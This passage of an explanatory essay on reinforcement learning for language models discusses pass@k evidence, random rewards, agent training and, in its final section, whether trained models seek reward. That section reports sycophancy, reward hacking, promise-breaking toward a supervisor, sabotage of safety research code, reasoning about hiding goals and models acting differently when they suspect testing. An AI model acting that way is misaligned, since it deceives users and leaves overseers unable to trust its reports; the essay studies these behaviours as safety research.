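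The bandit objection survives, because RLVR on single answers still has one prompt, one answer and one reward. So does Panchenko's point about information, since the answer key is complete before training starts. Agents that use tools over many steps are different:

| Criterion | RLVR on single answers | RLVR for agents with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Actions affect later states | Only within the answer | Yes, through the environment |
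| Uncertain transitions | None | Often |
| Exploration | Starts from a pretrained model, often with little or no KL penalty | The same, plus whatever the environment reveals |
| Reward is the true goal | Nearly, if only the final answer matters | Depends on the check |
| Gains beyond the starting model | Clear on one attempt, disputed over many | Some evidence even over many attempts |
| Learns while in use | Usually not | Usually not |

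AlphaZero discovered strategies that its untrained network had practically no chance of playing. Researchers have argued most about whether RLVR also leads a model to new solutions or only makes it more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success is

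$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to practically zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one answer. But with enough attempts, the base model solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

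Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems that include pictures, mostly using Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

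Longer training increased the trade-off. The table tracks one GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. MATH500 is an easier test from outside the training set. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| Model | Omni-MATH test | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
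| After 300 steps | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the RL-trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500, even with 256 attempts. PPO and four other algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's recovered only part of the performance it had lost.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its solutions) beat its base model at every number of attempts. By this measure, distillation expanded what the model could do, unlike RL. As with s1.1, though, the imitated solutions came from a model that had been trained with RL.

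Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps RL by letting the model earn its first rewards, but also limits it, because nearly all the model's attempts resemble what it would have written without RL and the unusual ones are mostly nonsense. By contrast, RL in Go or Atari games often starts from scratch, with far fewer actions to choose from.

### Lucky guesses and wasted training

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check the reasoning, and compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by RLVR. By this measure, the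 RL-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the other half use flawed reasoning. The sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and the flawed ones 30%, so the average reward is 0.6. In GRPO, sound attempts have an average advantage of about +0.6 and flawed ones about −0.6. Some flawed attempts still earn a reward, but over many updates training favors sound reasoning.

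But guessing can't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. They saw the same pattern in code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues used a small model as judge, which may be biased by how a solution looks, although they confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

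In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged RL, Liu and colleagues blamed earlier results on short training runs. They suspected that those experiments had used a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's team found new reasoning patterns after RLVR but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Longer training alone is not a convincing remedy, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as their run continued.

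*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. RLVR often samples eight answers to each question. If one of the eight is right, the model probably solves that question around one time in eight, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that question can't raise pass@256 much, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can make it less likely to solve other questions. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

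Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A fall in total pass@k can therefore hide real gains. They then gave most of the weight in training to problems that the model rarely or never solved. On the 2025 AIME, this version solved 19 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, against 16 for the base model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. On three other tests, it only matched the base model or beat it by a fraction of a point.

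Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If its chance of success is one in 1,000, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that ordinary RLVR left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, but argues that choosing better training problems can raise pass@256.

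### When better steps become a new ability

A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so any base model would solve everything with unlimited attempts. The dispute is about what it can solve in a practical number of attempts, and for long solutions, small improvements at each step can make a large difference. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "multiplicative barrier". If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can then solve problems that previously took too many attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

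Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026) that models can learn a new skill during RL by combining skills they already have. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this with a small artificial language of rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. RL taught the model to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but then progress stalled.

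*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL could extend a model's skill from single arithmetic problems to chains of three to five if supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL on the longer chains achieved nothing, even though the model had every separate skill it needed. These results conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. The difference may depend on whether the model ever combines two skills by chance, which gives RL a success to reward.

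### Training on random rewards

Some strange evidence about RLVR comes from rewards that don't depend on whether the answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual check with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
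|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do most of this. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often reasoned by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

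Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues later found that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits large updates, prevents this. Clipping blocks some updates and lets others through, and the net effect can strengthen behaviors the model already had.

Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two competing explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that useless rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. The other explanation is that strong models of any family improve under such rewards, and that the clipping effect is too weak to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under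 random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized several RL papers, including this one, for comparing trained models with weakly prompted base models. They argue that RL should at least beat a standard prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. If part of a gain comes from learning to put the answer in a box, a better prompt could produce that part without RL.

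These results are a good reason to distrust small RLVR gains on Qwen models and old tests, but they are weak evidence that models learn nothing from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with useless rewards, while OLMo still improved with correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly worked better than useless ones even for Qwen.

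*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used this odd result as a test, applying RL to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved with any reward, while later ones improved with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only on versions that had gone through a further stage of training. So whether RL seems to teach a model or just to uncover what it knows depends partly on when in the model's development RL is applied.

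### Agents that act over many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more if a model could act, see the result and act again. Their critics and later researchers have since tested this. Such repeated interaction is also what gives RLVR the structure of a full MDP.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first search for the film and then for the director. Making more attempts with only one search each can't replace the second search. The researchers compared GRPO with SFT on expert demonstrations, using the same 200 questions for both. They then counted how many of 100 test problems of each kind a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches each.

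| Type of problem | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the agent gained five solvable problems after RL and lost one. Zhai and colleagues present this as an expansion of what the agent can do, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The contrast with SFT is more convincing, since nine problems were solvable only after RL and one only after SFT. RL made the model favor existing search strategies that tended to end in a correct answer, and it didn't seem to invent new ones. Most of the improvement was in how the model used what it found.

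A larger set of tests supports the same conclusion. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after RL on writing code, using software tools, querying databases and crossing a frozen lake in a simple grid game. The RL-trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Their advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had only a few turns to finish.

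Zhu and colleagues then put the original and RL-trained versions of an agent in the same situation and compared their next actions. The RL-trained agent chose better in only 42.8% of situations in the lake game and 46.8% in the coding task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After such a mistake, the RL-trained agent finished the lake game 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the original.

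One would expect this from a system that learns from its own attempts. Unlike the kart-racing network, an agent in RL makes mistakes all the time and earns a reward only if it recovers from them. But training on the final result gives it little reason to avoid mistakes it can fix later, which would be a serious fault in an agent that moves money or deletes files. Varying the number of turns during training reduced the problem.

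Each of the RL-trained agent's actions was still fairly likely under the original model, but the complete sequences were not. On a test of computer tasks, the trained agent assigned its own successful runs a probability about $10^{99}$ times as high as the original model did. The original model could have succeeded in other ways, so this ratio doesn't measure how much harder the task was for it. But it does show that the original model's ability to do each step is weak evidence that it could do the whole task.

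### At most one bit per attempt

Another argument that RLVR can't teach much starts from the amount of feedback. John Schulman, by then at the company Thinking Machines, set it out with colleagues in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A policy gradient update is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, so everything the update reveals about the task has to come through the score. If the score is pass or fail and the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in bits is at most

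$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time and 0.08 bits at 1%. If the model always fails, it learns nothing. An attempt can run to thousands of tokens, while supervised learning gets some information from each token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had room to store about 3 bits for every token of its training data.

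By this count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Schulman and colleagues tested a consequence of the argument by freezing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and training only an add-on of 3 million parameters, using RL on mathematics problems. This worked as well as training the whole model. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, so the add-on had more than enough capacity to store them.

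Karpathy put the complaint more bluntly in his 2025 interview with Patel, calling RL terrible because a single number at the end of a long attempt raises or lowers the probability of every step, including the mistaken steps in a solution that happened to work. He said a person would review the solution to work out which parts had been useful. But he added that the earlier methods were much worse, since they could only imitate.

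The limit applies to information about the reward, which isn't the same as skill. AlphaZero, for example, became skilled at chess starting from the game's short rules. Similarly, a mathematical proof follows from axioms that fit on a page. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the success of RL in language models as a puzzle for the simple bit-counting argument.

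Schulman and colleagues also warn that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An agent that learned to predict what its tools would return could learn much more from each attempt. So the argument shows that today's RLVR learns inefficiently from experience, but it doesn't show that RLVR can't lead to new abilities.

### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton have a more demanding idea of what RL should be. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience rather than from human data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* recounts a similar argument from Sutton's 2019 essay, that the biggest advances come from systems that learn with a lot of computation and little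 built-in human knowledge.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn what people would say rather than what will happen if they act. He also rejects the usual division between training and use. "All learning is continual," he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he thinks the field needs the term "continual learning" only because its habits are strange.

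Most RLVR fails this test. Developers train a model on a fixed set of problems and then freeze it, so it doesn't learn from the mistakes it makes with users. Cursor comes closer by training on what its users do, although its model improves through new releases rather than continuously.

But the test also excludes some of the best-known RL. DeepMind finished training AlphaGo before its match against Lee Sedol, and the program learned nothing from losing the fourth game. Sutton can reply that such systems were limited too, and that he is describing where RL should go. That is a reasonable research aim, but a poor reason to count AlphaZero as RL and exclude RLVR.

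His objection to human data is a separate problem, and Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution applies to it too. If a zebra is born with most of what it needs to run and is still doing RL when it learns from experience, a pretrained model can also be doing RL when it learns from its own attempts. The comparison doesn't show how much the model learns from those attempts.

### What the proofs of 2026 settle

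Most of the pass@k studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. In 2026, much larger systems began to solve problems that nobody had solved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), an OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematics problems it tried, mostly with a single prompt. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The proof came with a version that software had checked, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

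These proofs didn't exist when the models were trained, so the models can't only be retrieving solutions from their training data. It is harder to refute the claim that they only recombine what they learned in pretraining, because almost anything can be described as recombination. A new proof, whether by a person or a model, is a new arrangement of valid steps, most of them familiar. If recombination can produce results like these, we can't infer much about a system's limits from the fact that it recombines.

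The proofs don't show that RL was responsible for them. Better pretraining, more computation for each answer, or software that ran many attempts and kept the best could each have contributed, and the laboratories haven't published enough about the training to separate these effects. Outsiders also can't assume that the results for small Qwen models apply to these systems. Yue and colleagues' experiment is still missing for these systems. Someone with access could run it by giving the same open problems to the model from before RL, allowing it thousands of attempts, and having software check every proof. Lucky guesses would hardly affect the result, since a wrong proof fails the check.

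## Whether trained models behave as if they seek reward

Whether RLHF counts as RL also matters for safety, because many older worries about AI concern agents that pursue reward. Such an agent might cheat whenever cheating scored better, behave well only while it was being scored, or try to take over the scoring. If RLHF is barely RL, models trained with it should show little of this behavior, and the much heavier RL used for reasoning models should produce more.

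To test that, it helps to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking can be a habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Reward-seeking is broader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores or monitors it, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may never cheat if its graders reward honest work.

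### Flattery after RLHF

The best-known fault of RLHF models is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

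Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to the labelers. In about 15,000 recorded comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The reward model for Claude 2 had learned this preference, and scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during RL, but the model was already sycophantic when RL began, so pretraining and supervised examples probably contributed too.

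On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy.

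Sycophancy is good evidence that RLHF can pass on the faults of its reward to a model, as the work on over-optimization would suggest. But it is weak evidence that the model seeks reward, because a model rewarded for agreeing will learn to agree whether or not it has learned that its answers are scored. Fine-tuning on the answers that users rated highly would probably teach much the same behavior.

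### Teaching o3 what its grader wanted

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers want. Researchers can write prompts in which the grader rewards something else. In one test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 was supposed to give a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. However, a capable model may recognize such tests and respond with whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

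Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, instead changed what the model had learned. They fine-tuned one copy of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals saying that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, not how any AI model behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

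A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. The first term is how often the model uses the feature when it has learned that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. If the two rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. The other party is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. In early trials without a second party, this happened.

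The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run in the development of o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Testing every pair in both directions took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other parties. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, which would probably have widened those gaps too. The increase in the grader's advantage was large on short Python problems but small or uncertain on some longer programming tasks.

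Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it then broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
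| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% is roughly its normal behavior. The 9% is more informative, because learning that honesty scored well made the model mostly honest even though the documents said leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

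Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tried the method on two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

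This is the best evidence for the second half of the prediction, but it comes from one run, mostly on coding, and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released. The evidence from transcripts is less consistent. In earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reasoning about graders increased over the same run. But on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about graders in nearly the same share of cases, 30% to 32%. Transcripts are also an imperfect measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, or write about its graders and then ignore them. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight that lies outside the scenario, and not all of it is reward-seeking.

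### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to reward hack may also start to misbehave in ways that earn no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained Anthropic model about ways to cheat, using either invented documents or prompts. One way was to make a program exit early with a code that the test software counted as success. The researchers then trained the model with RL on some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models.

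The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful ones in about half of its responses. Ordinary RLHF safety training made it behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct remained in agent tasks.

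Changing one line of the training prompt to describe cheating as acceptable reduced the model's other misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated over 99% of the time. The environments and rewards were the same, so reward alone can't explain why the misconduct spread. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* proposes that cheating against the rules suggests a malicious personality, while cheating with permission doesn't. On this account, training that reinforces forbidden cheating also brings out the rest of that personality.

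On this account, the sabotage wasn't an attempt to get reward. RL can therefore make a model dangerous without making it a reward-seeker, and a developer who looked only for reward-seeking would miss the danger.

The result may depend on how the model learned about cheating. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce the result with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models of several sizes. These models learned to cheat consistently but showed wider misconduct less consistently. The post's own experiment used only RL and produced cheating without the severe misconduct that Anthropic had seen.

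### Habits without a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. In a policy gradient method, reward only scales the updates, so the model doesn't have to observe it or represent it. A high reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward.

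Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. If the robot later learns that the button causes the rewards, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to do so. It may keep collecting trash instead.

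In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This habit earned the reward during training but failed once the coin was somewhere else.

Critics replied that this works better for simple agents than for models that understand how they are trained. No grader rewards exactly what its developers intend. Where the reward differs from the intent, a model that works out what the grader checks will score higher than one that just does the task, so training should favor it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that a model pursuing it doesn't need to reason about how high scores might serve some other aim. But the same reasoning makes related motives plausible. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking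 AIs* mentions an AI that wants each of its actions reinforced, rather than a high reward for the whole episode. The two kinds of AI could be hard to tell apart during training.

Part of this dispute is about the training environments. In a discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, one participant said it was easy to imagine training that selected for reward throughout and still didn't produce an agent that pursued it. They expected the other side to answer that the environments must have been inadequate. Unless that side can say in advance what sort of environments would be enough, it could explain away any result this way.

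### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to make such claims measurable. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because every training environment has a grader.

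A rough calculation, much simpler than their framework, shows why training in a variety of environments could matter. Suppose each environment has its own useful habit, and the model starts out 100 times as likely to rely on that habit as on guessing what the grader will reward. Each round of training in an environment multiplies the weight of any strategy that works there by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, both strategies have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 100 times as common.

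If the 1,000 rounds are spread over 100 environments, each environment's habit gets only ten rounds and grows by about 10%. Guessing what the grader will reward helps in every environment, so it gets all 1,000 rounds and grows about 21,000-fold. It ends up about 190 times as common as any one environment's habit.

Real training reinforces only what the model tries, so a very rare strategy may never be reinforced. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats the outcome as depending on both how much a pattern of thought leads to its own reinforcement and how likely the model was to have it initially. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, more variety can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when variety and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales.

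Variety should also favor other general strategies, including arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work. Trying to do what the user asked works in most environments too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over trying to do what the user asked only where the grader rewards something else, so better graders should weaken the pressure toward reward-seeking even if training is highly varied. The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because they compare earlier and later points in one run rather than runs with more and less variety.

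### Telling habits from reward-seeking

If a model follows only fixed habits, new information about its grader shouldn't change what it does. The late o3 checkpoint went from breaking 87% of its promises to breaking 9% when that information changed, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit of cheating or of honesty. Turner could still answer that finding out what a grader checks is itself a habit, which RL on coding tasks would reinforce. That habit is reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition. Their test doesn't show whether the model values reward for itself, uses it to protect some other aim, or has no lasting goal.

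Evidence from inside the network could help distinguish reward-seeking from habit. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. If the behavior had been a habit that didn't involve the grader, suppressing that representation should not have changed it.

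In another test, based on Turner's robot, researchers could give a model an easy way to change its own score that resembles nothing it did in training. A model with reward as its goal should take the opportunity, while one that had only learned good ways of doing tasks should mostly ignore it. Researchers could also convince the model that nothing would score its work. A model acting from habit should behave as before, but a reward-seeker would have no reason to keep up the behavior it had adopted for the grader.

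That last condition is difficult to create, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose transcripts supported almost any interpretation, because it reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think. The same problem affects tests of released models. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned the possibility of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The rates could be low because Astra is more honest or because it is better at recognizing tests.

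The most useful experiment for the argument about RLHF would train two copies of one base model, one with RLHF and the other with RL on checkable answers. Both would get the same number of updates and equally varied prompts. Researchers could then measure the grader gap in each. If the gaps were similar, the amount of RL would matter more than the type of reward. If only the second copy followed its grader, that would be a practical reason to treat RLHF as a different kind of training, whatever its formal definition.
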